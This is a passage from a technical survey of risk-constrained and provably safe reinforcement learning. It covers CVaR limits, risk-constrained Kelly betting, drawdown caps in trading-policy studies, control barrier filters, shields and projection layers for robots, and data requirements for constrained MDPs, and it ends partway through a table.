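| Standard deviation | 10.5% | 3.5% |
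| Probability of losing 5% or more | 5% | 5% |
| 95% value at risk | −8% | −6% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% (CVaR) | 40% | 10% |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) tells the assets apart because it averages the losses in the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made it practical with a formula that avoids sorting the outcomes first. For the worst share p of outcomes,

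$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(Z)=\min_u\Big\{u+\frac1p\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-u)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold u by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second by the same amount times Pr(Z > u)/p. For a continuous distribution, the two effects cancel when exactly a share p of outcomes lies above u, which makes u the value at risk. The second term is then the average excess over u in the tail. For A, u = −8% gives −8 + (0.05 × 48)/0.05 = 40.

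The formula also works when losses take only a few values. If A's bad outcome had a probability of 4%, the worst 5% of outcomes would be made up of that 4% and 1% of good outcomes, and the CVaR would be 30.4%. At 6%, the CVaR would be 40%. Value at risk jumps from −8% to 40% as the probability passes 5%. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) treats such cases in full, because practical models often consist of a finite list of scenarios.

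They also point out that CVaR is coherent, which means, among other things, that the risk of two positions together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk can violate this. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing everything and otherwise just return the money. Each has a 95% value at risk of zero. If the investor splits the money between them, the chance of at least one default is 7.8% and the value at risk rises to 50%, so the measure penalises diversification. The CVaR falls from 80% to 51.6%.

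With N equally likely scenarios, a planner can replace each term (Zᵢ − u)₊ with a variable that must be at least zero and at least Zᵢ − u. If each loss is linear in the portfolio weights, the problem becomes a linear programme. Rockafellar and Uryasev's method also calculates value at risk, and a portfolio with a low CVaR must also have a low value at risk.

Suppose the investor puts a share w in A and the rest in B, with a limit of 20% on CVaR. The loss in the bad state is (10 + 30w)%, so w can be at most one third. Without the limit, an investor who wants the highest average return would hold only A. The limit halves the loss in the bad state and lowers the average return from 5.6% to 5.3%. A limit on value at risk would have allowed the investor to put everything in A.

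The limit does not affect an investor who maximises expected log growth. Even without the limit, that investor would put only 20% in A, with a CVaR of 16%, because a large loss lowers the logarithm of wealth more than an equal gain raises it.

### Adding the tail to a constrained learner

CVaR is not an expected total of a cost, so it does not fit directly into a constrained Markov decision process. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula removes this obstacle. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, let the learner choose the threshold along with the policy. In the notation used here, the problem becomes

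$$\max_{\pi,\,u}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u+\frac1p\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(Z-u)_+\big]\le d .$$

This is equivalent to the original constraint. CVaR is the minimum of the left side over u, so if some u satisfies the inequality, CVaR is at most d. Conversely, if a policy's CVaR is at most d, setting u to the policy's value at risk satisfies the inequality.

After running a batch of episodes, the algorithm raises the threshold u if more than a share p of the episodes lost more than u, and lowers it otherwise. It then improves the policy at the current multiplier. Finally, it adjusts the multiplier as in the ordinary primal-dual loop, using the estimated CVaR instead of the expected cost. The threshold changes fastest and the multiplier slowest, so each quantity has time to settle before the slower ones change much.

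The policy also needs the loss so far as an input, since an investor close to the threshold should act differently from one far below it. Chow and colleagues add the remaining allowance to the state, which starts at u and falls with every cost. At the end of the episode, the learner is penalized for any total cost above u. For a limit on final wealth, current wealth already contains this information, so the only other input needed is the threshold.

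Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges with probability 1, but only to a locally optimal policy. They tested it on deciding when to accept a price and on choosing online advertisements, not on portfolios. At p = 5%, the learner can use only about five episodes in a batch of 100 to work out how to change the policy to reduce tail losses.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a wider family of risk measures of the same form, a threshold plus the expected value of some function of the excess. The paper applies the measure to the reward at each step instead of the total for an episode. For fixed thresholds, the problem is then an ordinary constrained Markov decision process with altered rewards, so the duality gap is zero if Slater's condition holds.

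Finding the thresholds is harder. The constraint is linear in the occupancy measure for a fixed u and convex in u for a fixed policy, but it is not convex in both together, so a search over both can stop at a point that isn't optimal. Lee and colleagues prove that their Lagrangian method has no duality gap if Slater's condition holds throughout a region of thresholds that contains the best one. They leave open whether this is true in general. Each change to a threshold or multiplier also requires a nearly optimal policy, so training takes a lot of computation. Their experiments use simulated robots. The trained agents recorded no safety violations in four navigation tasks, but in one of them the reward was 2.6, compared with 24.3 for an unconstrained learner.

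### One period, final wealth or drawdown

An investor can apply a limit to the loss in each period, to the loss at the end, or to the drawdown, which is the fall from the highest value so far:

$$\text{drawdown at }t=1-\frac{W_t}{\max_{k\le t}W_k}.$$

Three possible histories of a portfolio that starts at 100 show how far apart these can be:

| History | Worst month | Result at the end | Largest drawdown |
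|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 2% a month for two years | −2% | −38% | 38% |
| Falls to 70 in one month, then recovers to 110 | −30% | +10% | 30% |
| Doubles, then loses 3% a month for a year | −3% | +39% | 31% |

A limit of 5% on monthly losses permits the first history, which is the worst for someone who needs the money after two years. A limit on the final loss permits the other two. Whether the investor should care about those two histories depends on what happens before the end of the period. For example, if a fund's clients withdraw their money after a 30% fall, the fund may close before the recovery.

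Averaging over many runs creates another difference between measuring risk per step and measuring it on the final loss. Suppose that one investor in 20 loses 2% every month for two years while the others never lose, or that every investor loses 2% in one month out of 20. Apart from discounting, the per-step measure of Lee and colleagues pools all the months, and the worst 5% of them have an average loss of 2% in both cases. The CVaR of the final loss is 38% in the first case but far lower in the second, where the bad months are spread over everyone.

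Uryasev has also defined a conditional drawdown at risk, which carries the idea of tail averaging over to drawdowns.

### A betting rule with a proof

Maximising log growth prevents ruin, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it still allows large losses. The standard example is the Kelly bet. In 1956, John Kelly worked out what fraction of their wealth a gambler should stake on each bet to make that wealth grow fastest. On an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the Kelly stake is 20% of current wealth, and wealth grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. A gambler who loses the first two bets is left with 64% of their starting wealth, and this happens to 16% of gamblers.

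Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, limit the probability β that wealth ever falls below a fraction α of its starting value. They cannot solve this problem directly, so they replace the limit with a stricter condition that is easy to check. If X is the factor by which one bet multiplies wealth, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^{-\rho}\big]\le 1,\qquad \rho=\frac{\log\beta}{\log\alpha}.$$

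The proof uses wealth, measured relative to its starting value, raised to the power −ρ. This quantity starts at 1 and, under the condition, does not grow on average. If wealth ever drops below α, the quantity exceeds α to the power −ρ, which equals 1/β. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has a probability of at most β of ever exceeding 1/β, so the probability that wealth ever drops below α is also at most β.

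For α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, ρ is about 6.46. On the even-money bet with stake b, the condition reads

$$0.6\,(1+b)^{-6.46}+0.4\,(1-b)^{-6.46}\le 1,$$

which allows a stake of about 5.4%. The gambler now has at most a 10% chance of ever losing more than 30% of the starting wealth. The same condition limits the chance of losing half of it to 0.5 to the power 6.46, or 1.1%. Growth drops to 0.94% per bet, less than half the Kelly rate. The Kelly stake itself satisfies the condition only for ρ up to 1, so for Kelly betting the proof bounds the chance of losing half at 50%.

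With many bets at once, the condition is convex in the stakes, so standard software can find the best ones. Busseti and colleagues tested this on 19 risky bets with 100 possible joint outcomes, simulating 10,000 runs of 100 rounds. Under Kelly betting, wealth fell below 70% of its starting value in 40% of runs. The condition guaranteed that this would happen at most 10% of the time, and it happened in 7.3% of runs. Growth fell from 6.2% to 4.3% per round. When they relaxed ρ until the simulated risk was close to 10%, growth rose to 4.7%. Scaling down all the Kelly bets by the same factor gave growth of about 3.5% at that risk. In another test, with a continuous distribution of returns, the scaled-down Kelly bets did essentially as well as the new method.

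The theorem covers only losses measured from the starting wealth, so it doesn't apply to a gambler who first doubles the money and then loses a third of it. No fixed stake could satisfy a similar limit on drawdown, the loss from peak wealth, over an unlimited number of bets. Seven losses in a row at a stake of 5.4% produce a drawdown of 32%, and a gambler who keeps betting forever will eventually have such a streak.

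### Drawdown limits that hold with certainty

To respect a limit on drawdown from the peak, the investor has to reduce the stake as wealth falls. De Franco, Nicolle and Pham (2020), in *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information*, require wealth x to stay above a fraction q of its peak z with probability 1. In their model, asset prices can fall by any amount short of 100% between two trading dates. The investor must therefore be able to survive the loss of everything in risky assets, and this rules out short positions and borrowing. The cash that is left has to be worth at least qz, so the total share in risky assets can be at most

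$$1-q\,\frac zx .$$

If the largest permitted drawdown is 20%, an investor whose wealth is at its peak can put up to 20% of it in risky assets. After a 10% fall, the maximum is 11% of what remains, and at the limit it is zero. Cash earns nothing in this model, so an investor who reached the limit could never recover.

De Franco and colleagues assume that the investor does not know the average return of each asset, but starts with a probability distribution for it and updates this distribution as prices arrive. De Franco and colleagues train neural networks to choose the weights for three risky assets, with the formula above as a cap. Errors in the estimated returns can make the investor poorer, but they cannot cause a loss beyond the drawdown limit, because the cap does not depend on the estimates. Few investors would accept this cap, because it gives up most of the return to protect against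 losing everything overnight, and a diversified stock portfolio has a negligible chance of doing that.

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) uses a forecast instead of the worst case. Its action filter calculates what the portfolio would be worth the next day if the return on every stock were one standard deviation below its average over the past 20 days. If a trade would shrink the gap between the drawdown and its limit by more than 10% in a day under this forecast, the filter replaces it with the closest trade that would not.

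With a 20% limit and a portfolio at its peak, the forecast loss can be up to 2%. If the pessimistic return is −1% for every stock, the filter allows the investor to put the whole portfolio in stocks, whereas De Franco and colleagues' cap allows only 20%. But if returns follow a normal distribution, a stock's return is more than one standard deviation below its average on about one day in six. Using the pessimistic return for all stocks at once adds some caution on ordinary days, when some stocks rise and others fall, but adds little in a crash, when most fall together.

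The rule may also forbid every trade in a portfolio without short positions once the drawdown exceeds the limit. The filter then requires a forecast recovery of at least a tenth of the excess, which neither cash nor stocks with negative pessimistic returns can provide.

### What the trading experiments found

Orra and colleagues tested their filter on 30 stocks in each of four countries. The policy first imitated a blend of five trading strategies on data from 2010 to 2020. It then trained on actual returns from 2021 to 2023, and the test ran from January 2024 to September 2025. Every purchase and sale cost 0.1%. The baselines included stock indices, simple trading rules, classical portfolio optimisation and a range of learned policies, among them PPO. Results for the learned policies are averages over five training runs:

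| Market | Return: filtered policy | Return: buy and hold | Largest drawdown: filtered policy | Largest drawdown: buy and hold | Largest drawdown: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.0% | 30.6% | 18.0% | 15.9% | 16.2% |
| United Kingdom | 64.2% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 17.3% | 13.5% |
| India | 34.1% | 16.1% | 15.2% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| Taiwan | 106.8% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 33.8% | 26.5% |

The filtered policy earned the highest return in every market, but plain PPO, which has no filter, had smaller drawdowns in the United States and Taiwan. The best evidence for the filter comes from removing it and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. On the American stocks, this raised the largest drawdown from 18.0% to 25.9% and lowered the return only slightly, from 54.0% to 53.0%. The filter reduced drawdown but did not enforce a fixed maximum. In Taiwan, the drawdown was 28.4%, well above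 20%, the loosest limit in the American tests.

The data may also make all of these strategies look better than they are. For Britain and Taiwan, Orra and colleagues chose the 30 companies with the highest market value. If they used recent values, the data exclude companies that collapsed during the period, and therefore some of the largest losses.

A penalty for drawdown did less well in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (Yerra and Allam, 2026). Yerra and Allam gave a PPO agent prices and technical indicators for 30 technology-heavy NASDAQ stocks, and a language model's scores of the news for sentiment, risk, confidence and expected volatility. The agent trained on data from 2013 to 2018 and traded from 2019 to 2023, again with a trading cost of 0.1%. It returned 190%, with a largest drawdown of 42.5% and an average loss of 4.17% on the worst 5%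 of days. Holding all 30 stocks in equal amounts returned 244%, with a largest drawdown of 36.7% and an average loss of 4.01% on the worst 5% of days.

A larger penalty would probably not have helped. According to the published formula, a gain of 1% of the starting wealth adds 0.000001 to the reward, while each day spent 10% below the peak subtracts 0.001, a thousand times as much. The best policy for this reward would hold almost only cash. Either training ended far from that policy, or the software scaled the two terms differently. Yerra and Allam also ran another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, on the same inputs. Its average Sharpe ratio, the return above a riskless investment divided by the standard deviation, was 1.06 over seven training runs. The PPO agent averaged 0.92 over 21 runs, and the equal holding had 1.03.

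Their work also shows that returns can depend heavily on the assumed cost of trading. A simpler strategy bought the ten stocks with the best news scores every day and returned 307%, compared with 244% from holding all the stocks. This advantage disappeared when the cost per trade rose from 0.1% to 0.2%. The strategy also did worse than an equal holding within each of three groups of stocks with similar amounts of news, so its lead came mostly from the groups it favoured.

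The vine copula study by Gelissen and Yuan penalizes each period's CVaR. A vine copula models how several assets move together by combining models of pairs. Gelissen and Yuan used it to simulate price histories for training and to generate scenarios for estimating CVaR. In a test on seven assets over 22 months, the average of ten trained policies had annual growth of 34% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.31, beating six benchmarks on both measures. Training on a mixture of simulated and real histories led to 41.5% less trading than training on real histories alone, with similar growth.

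Neither of these studies sets a limit that its policy must satisfy. Zhang likewise puts CVaR or drawdown into the reward as a penalty. An investor who has promised clients a CVaR of at most 20% would still have to tune the penalty to meet that limit.

### Rare losses and changing markets

All but the most pessimistic guarantees in this field depend on knowing the distribution of returns. Under the betting rule, if the gambler believes that the bet wins 60% of the time but the true figure is 55%, a stake of 5.4% no longer satisfies the condition. The proven upper limit on the chance of falling below 70% of the starting wealth then rises from 10% to about 38%. To restore the original guarantee, the gambler would have to halve the stake to 2.7%. Estimating the win rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 bets.

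Tail losses are harder to estimate because they are rare. The worst 5% of 22 months is about one month. If asset A's returns are monthly, an investor with 22 months of data has a 32% chance of never having seen it lose, and in that case would estimate its CVaR as a gain of 8%. Choosing among many assets with an optimiser makes this problem worse, because the optimiser tends to select those whose bad months are missing from the record.

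A simulator can generate any number of bad months, but their frequency and size still come from the same short record. Suppose the fitted model gives the bad state a probability of 4% instead of 5%. The estimated CVaR of asset A then drops from 40% to 30.4%. With a CVaR limit of 20%, the investor could put 56% of the portfolio in A under this model, instead of one third, and the portfolio's true CVaR would be 26.8%, almost seven percentage points over the limit.

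Gelissen and Yuan derive the same amplification in general. An error in the model's probabilities can change CVaR by up to that error times the range of possible losses, divided by p. They also bound how errors in the vine copula's parameters affect the modelled returns, but this bound weakens quickly as the number of assets grows. For seven assets, halving the bound requires parameter errors about 8,000 times smaller. In its simplest form, the bound is uninformative about the modelled probabilities unless those errors are below roughly 10⁻⁷⁸, so it cannot be used to certify a real portfolio.

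Markets also change, and Yerra and Allam attribute part of their strategy's weakness to weights fitted on 2013 to 2018 and kept through the artificial intelligence boom of 2022 and 2023, when some stocks rose on days with negative or risky news. Orra and colleagues' filter uses a 20-day window, so it adapts much faster. But after a calm month it forecasts small losses and permits large positions, even if prices are about to fall suddenly. De Franco and colleagues' cap doesn't depend on the market being calm, so it works in any market.

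A longer record would help in estimating rare losses, but the older data come from a different market. An investor needs 59 months of data to have a 95% chance of seeing asset A's bad outcome at least once. Estimating how often it occurs to within one percentage point requires about 1,825 months of data, or 152 years.

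## Blocking unsafe actions before they are executed

An investor may wait years to observe a single rare loss, but an engineer needs only an afternoon to measure how hard a robot brakes. If the engineer also knows where the obstacles are, an action filter can block any action that would make a collision unavoidable. This guarantee holds even if the policy is badly trained or untrained, because the proof does not depend on what the policy has learned. The cap on risky assets that enforces a drawdown limit with certainty works the same way.

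*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this claim. If a robot starts in a safe state and a valid filter checks each action, its probability of failure is zero under every policy that a learning algorithm tries, including the first random one. The filter does not depend on the task, so engineers can build it once and reuse it for any number of policies, as long as the robot and the definition of failure stay the same.

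### Stopping before a wall

Suppose a robot is x = 1 m from a wall, is driving straight at it at v = 3 m/s, and can brake at up to b = 2 m/s². It has not hit anything, but it needs v²/(2b) = 2.25 m to stop, so a collision is already certain. Forbidding contact with the wall is therefore not enough. An action that breaks no constraint now can still make a later failure unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

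The engineer therefore defines a safe set, which contains only states from which the robot can remain safe. Here these are the states in which it can still stop in time. Let

$$h(x,v)=x-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The safe set consists of all states with h ≥ 0. At each step, the filter allows only actions that satisfy the discrete-time control barrier condition,

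$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1 .$$

If every state in the safe set has at least one such action, h is a control barrier function. Applying the condition t times gives h(s_t) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ h(s₀), which is never negative if the robot starts in the safe set. A smaller α makes the system approach the boundary more slowly, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains. The safe policy updates tested on a humanoid and a drone apply a similar condition to the policy's parameters.

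If the robot holds an acceleration a for a step of length Δt, then

$$h(s_{t+1})=h(s_t)-\Big(1+\frac ab\Big)\Big(v\,\Delta t+\tfrac12a\,\Delta t^2\Big).$$

The second bracket is the distance travelled during the step. Under full braking, a = −b, the first bracket is zero and h does not change, so full braking always satisfies the condition while the robot is moving. If the policy proposes something that violates the condition, the filter executes the nearest action that satisfies it. The table gives the result for a robot at 2 m/s whose policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², with steps of 0.1 seconds:

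| Distance to wall | h | Executed acceleration, α = 0.2 | Executed acceleration, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m | +1.0 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 0 | +1.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.0 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m | −1.6 m/s² | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |

Both settings prevent the collision. With α = 1, the filter leaves the policy alone for longer and then brakes hard.

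In more than one dimension, finding the nearest safe action usually means solving a small optimisation problem at every step. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a case with a simple formula, in which a robot sets its velocity directly and has one obstacle to avoid. The filter subtracts only the excess speed towards the obstacle. If the limit on that speed is 1 m/s and the proposed velocity is 1.5 m/s towards the obstacle and 1 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the obstacle to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

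### Shields and constraint surfaces

Shielding starts from a finite model of the robot and its surroundings. For example, suppose that at each step a robot on a track can change its speed by at most 1, and then moves as many cells as its new speed. At speed 3 with only two free cells ahead, it can slow to speed 2 and use up both cells, but on the next step it has to move at least one more cell and will collide.

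A computer can find such traps by repeatedly deleting states. In the first pass, it deletes every state in which all actions cause an immediate crash, such as speed 2 with no free cells. In the second pass, it deletes speed 3 with two free cells, because the only action that avoids an immediate crash leads to a deleted state. When a pass deletes nothing, the remaining states form the safe set, and the shield permits only actions that keep the robot inside it. Oh and colleagues point out that a shield relies on a finite abstraction, while a safety filter works directly with the original states, which are often continuous. A safety proof for the abstraction applies to the robot only if the abstraction covers everything the robot can do.

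ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes the learner's choices instead of correcting them afterwards. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, start from a constraint k(s) ≤ 0 and add a slack variable μ ≥ 0, so that

$$k(s)+\mu=0 .$$

The combinations of s and μ that solve this equation form a surface, and the learner chooses a direction along it. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by ATACOM's developers, compares this to a point moving on a sphere, which stays on the surface as long as its velocity is tangent to the sphere. If a robot's only constraint is not to touch a wall, the slack is its distance from the wall. The same policy output might move the robot at full speed in the middle of the room but only very slowly next to the wall. The learner can explore at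 random without a backup policy, and the robot does not have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

A real controller moves the robot in small straight steps, which take it slightly off a curved surface, so ATACOM adds a correction that pulls it back. Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on a simulated arm that played air hockey under 21 constraints on its joints, height and distance from the table's edges. With an accurate model of the arm, the arm broke at least one constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because the controller ran only 50 times a second and did not follow commands perfectly.

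Their experiment also shows why a robot might need to learn in the real world. The trained policy scored on 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real arm, because small differences in how the arm and the puck moved spoiled its aim. Liu and colleagues therefore continued training on the real arm, with ATACOM restricting its movements.

### Six hours of training on a real arm

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) trained a real industrial arm from scratch. Every tenth of a second, a neural network proposed a change in each of the arm's six joint angles. A further layer then found the change closest to the proposed one that satisfied 56 constraints, 36 on the joints' position, speed and torque and 20 on collisions. Near an obstacle, a collision constraint set a limit on the speed of approach that was proportional to the distance from the obstacle minus a safety margin,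 much like the barrier condition.

Pham and colleagues first tried penalizing collisions on a simpler simulated arm. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, and with a penalty of 1,000 it stayed near its starting position. In simulations of an industrial arm, a layer that corrected unsafe actions before they were executed prevented all collisions over 7,000 training episodes. The layer also sped up learning when the researchers updated the network twice after each batch. One update used the network's proposed actions, with a deduction for unsafe ones, and the other used the corrected actions. This version reached a reward of 700 after 3,250 episodes, compared with 5,350 for a network without the layer. A network that learned only from the corrected actions never reached 700.

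On the real arm, a policy trained without the layer knocked over a balloon while reaching for its target, and the constrained policy went around it. Pham and colleagues then let the arm learn to reach a fixed target next to a cake. In six hours of training, it never touched the cake. If each episode took 20 seconds, including the return to the start, the arm completed about 1,080 episodes. On their own, that many episodes without a collision can only rule out a collision rate above roughly 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Any claim of a lower rate depends on the model of the arm and on the camera that located the obstacle. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that constraints are hard to write down when the dynamics are uncertain, and that even a correct constraint can fail if the vision system is inaccurate.

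### A safe set from a backup policy

The safe set in the wall example has a formula, but most robots' safe sets do not. Oh and colleagues note that the standard method of computing the largest safe set, dynamic programming on a grid, does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. But a filter that forbids only immediate violations may be useless. In a simulated air hockey task, *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that ATACOM with this kind of constraint broke the safety rules about as much as an unconstrained learner.

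*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids computing the safe set in advance. It uses a backup policy and a small region already proved safe. The filter simulates the backup policy from a given state and counts that state as safe if the robot reaches the region within a fixed time without breaking a constraint. For the robot and the wall, the backup policy would be full braking, and the region would be the states in which the robot is standing still.

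Yun and colleagues train the backup policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the region safely and quickly. They do not have to prove that the policy is good, because a poor one fails more simulations and leaves the robot with fewer permitted states. They then train a second neural network on the task itself. Its last layer, a projection layer, replaces the proposed action with the nearest permitted one. The layer is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how changing the network's weights would affect the action the robot executes.

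The proof requires known dynamics without randomness, a starting state from which the backup policy succeeds, and a sufficiently fast controller. Yun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks in which the target path deliberately left the safe set. A vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to either side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. A drone with a ten-dimensional state had to fly a loop that peaked at 3.5 m, under a ceiling of 3 m. They trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy in 1,000 episodes:

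| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier filter (CBF-RL) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
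| New method, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| New method, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The barrier filter shows how cautious a filter can be. Its sideways error was 1.75 m, about the same as the 1.77 m that a vehicle driving straight down the middle of the lane would have over complete cycles of the path. No vehicle that stays in its lane could have an error below about 0.35 m, so the new method's 0.53 m is fairly close to the best possible. The high penalty was almost as safe as the new method, but it had about twice the error and no proof of safety.

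Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware, and they list uncertain dynamics as future work. The simulated tests confirm that the software works and that the filter allows good performance when its model is right. They provide little evidence about whether a real drone in gusty air would stay below the ceiling. The claim that the method scales is better supported, at least up to ten dimensions. Adding two walls to the drone task nearly tripled the number of inequalities the layer had to satisfy but increased the time per decision only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds.

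### Does filtering cost reward?

A common objection to filtering is that it reduces the policy's reward. The filter may forbid harmless actions because, according to *Safety with Agency* (2025), a barrier filter generally protects a smaller set of states than the largest possible safe set. A policy that doesn't account for its filter may also keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, making the robot jerk back and forth.

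Oh and colleagues reply that a perfect filter does not reduce reward in the long run if the policy trains with it in place. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the robot out of the largest safe set. A policy that never risks failure is therefore unaffected and receives the same reward as before, while the filter turns any other policy into one that never risks failure. This means the best filtered policy performs as well as the best safe policy, and a learning algorithm that normally converges will also converge with the filter in place.

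But the theorem compares the filtered policy only with policies that have no chance of failing. In the earlier example with two routes, a perfect filter would block the short route, so the robot would earn 6 instead of the 7 it can earn under a 1% limit on collisions. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, they can be arbitrarily large, so there may be no safe set.

Oh and colleagues tested safety filters on a simulated car-like robot in two tasks. Before each action, one filter ran a simulation to check whether a fallback policy could still stop the robot. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the trained policies achieved at least as much reward as those from constrained policy optimisation or an unfiltered learner. A faster filter, which used a neural network to estimate safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either baseline.

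Yun and colleagues measured how much it helps to train with the projection layer. When they added it only after training, the drone was still safe in every episode, but its tracking error was 41% to 45% higher. When they trained with the layer and then removed it, no episode was safe, evidently because the policy had come to rely on the layer for safety.

Some engineers would still like to remove the filter after training, because a humanoid has little computing power to spare and its sensors are noisy. Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for proposing actions that the filter had to correct. They tested the policies on a simulated navigation task in 1,000 random environments:

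| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Most of the success without a filter came from the penalty, since adding the filter during training raised the success rate by less than one percentage point. But the filter prevented violations during training, which the penalty alone could not do. Yang and colleagues also used both the penalty and the filter to train a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation. Without a filter, the real robot walked around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed steps 30 cm high. However, removing the filter gives up the guarantee, and a success rate of 92.7% is far too low for a robot that works near people.

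Choosing the nearest safe action at every step can also lead to more correction than necessary over a whole trip. A robot heading for a pillar may need a long series of growing corrections when one slight turn at the start would have been enough. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a neural network to estimate how much correction will still be necessary after each action, and let the filter correct early if this reduces later corrections. In a simulated drone task with two obstacles, this roughly halved the average total correction over 100 starting points. The filter uses the estimate only to choose among actions that already satisfy the barrier condition, so a bad estimate can lead to unnecessary correction but not to a collision.

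### When the model is wrong

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the robot and its surroundings. Suppose the brakes in the wall example are worn and deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. When the robot is 1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the filter calculates that it can just stop in time and applies full braking, but the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s.

The engineer can guard against this by assuming the weaker brakes. The robot must then approach more slowly, at no more than 1.73 m/s when it is 1 m away. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated air hockey. When their model understated the arm's top speed, the arm generally broke fewer constraints but hit the puck less hard. When the model overstated it, the policy gave commands that the arm could not follow, and violations increased.

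Moving obstacles are harder to model than brakes. Liu and colleagues put a simulated robot among ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns at up to 1.5 times the robot's top speed. When the robot knew their speeds exactly, it reached its target in time without a collision in 87% of episodes. This fell to 58% when it estimated the speeds from noisy positions, and to 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Exact knowledge did not guarantee success, because the obstacles could outrun the robot. A robot can also respect its constraints at every step and still end up with no safe move, which the Robohub article illustrates with a group of predators that work together to trap their prey.

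Without a reliable model, the learner can try to estimate the safe set from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding states from which the robot can stay safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The method works backwards from the last step, using a deliberately low estimate of the probability of staying safe. It needs an initial safe set and a known list of features whose weighted sums give the transition probabilities.

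The proof assumes that the engineer fixes the set in advance and uses independent data for each backward step. A learner that uses the same data to search for a safe set and to certify it does not meet these conditions. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore describe their shield, which updates as the robot collects data, as a practical template that would need a further proof.

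## How much data a provably safe policy requires

An action filter with a wrong model of the brakes can let a robot hit a wall. Similarly, when a learner estimates its model from data, its policy may meet the cost limit in the estimated model but exceed it in the real environment. For constrained Markov decision processes, theorists have worked out how much data is needed to prevent this with high probability. The amount depends on whether the final policy is allowed to exceed the limit slightly.

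### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, set two goals for the policy π̂ that a learner returns. Both require an expected reward within ε of the best feasible reward, but they differ in the expected cost they allow:

$$\text{relaxed feasibility: } J_c(\hat\pi)\le d+\varepsilon,\qquad \text{strict feasibility: } J_c(\hat\pi)\le d .$$

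Strict feasibility is still not certain, since an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. The theorems' guarantees hold with a probability that the designer chooses in advance. The data requirement grows only logarithmically as the allowed probability of error shrinks, so raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes less than five times as much data.

Enforcing the limit strictly takes more data. In the earlier example, the robot has two delivery routes and a 1% collision limit, with rewards now scaled to 1 for the short route and 0.6 for the collision-free long one. The best policy still takes the short route on 25% of trips and now earns 0.7. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the robot knows everything except the short route's collision rate, which is 4%.

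| | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Highest collision rate allowed | 2% | 1% |
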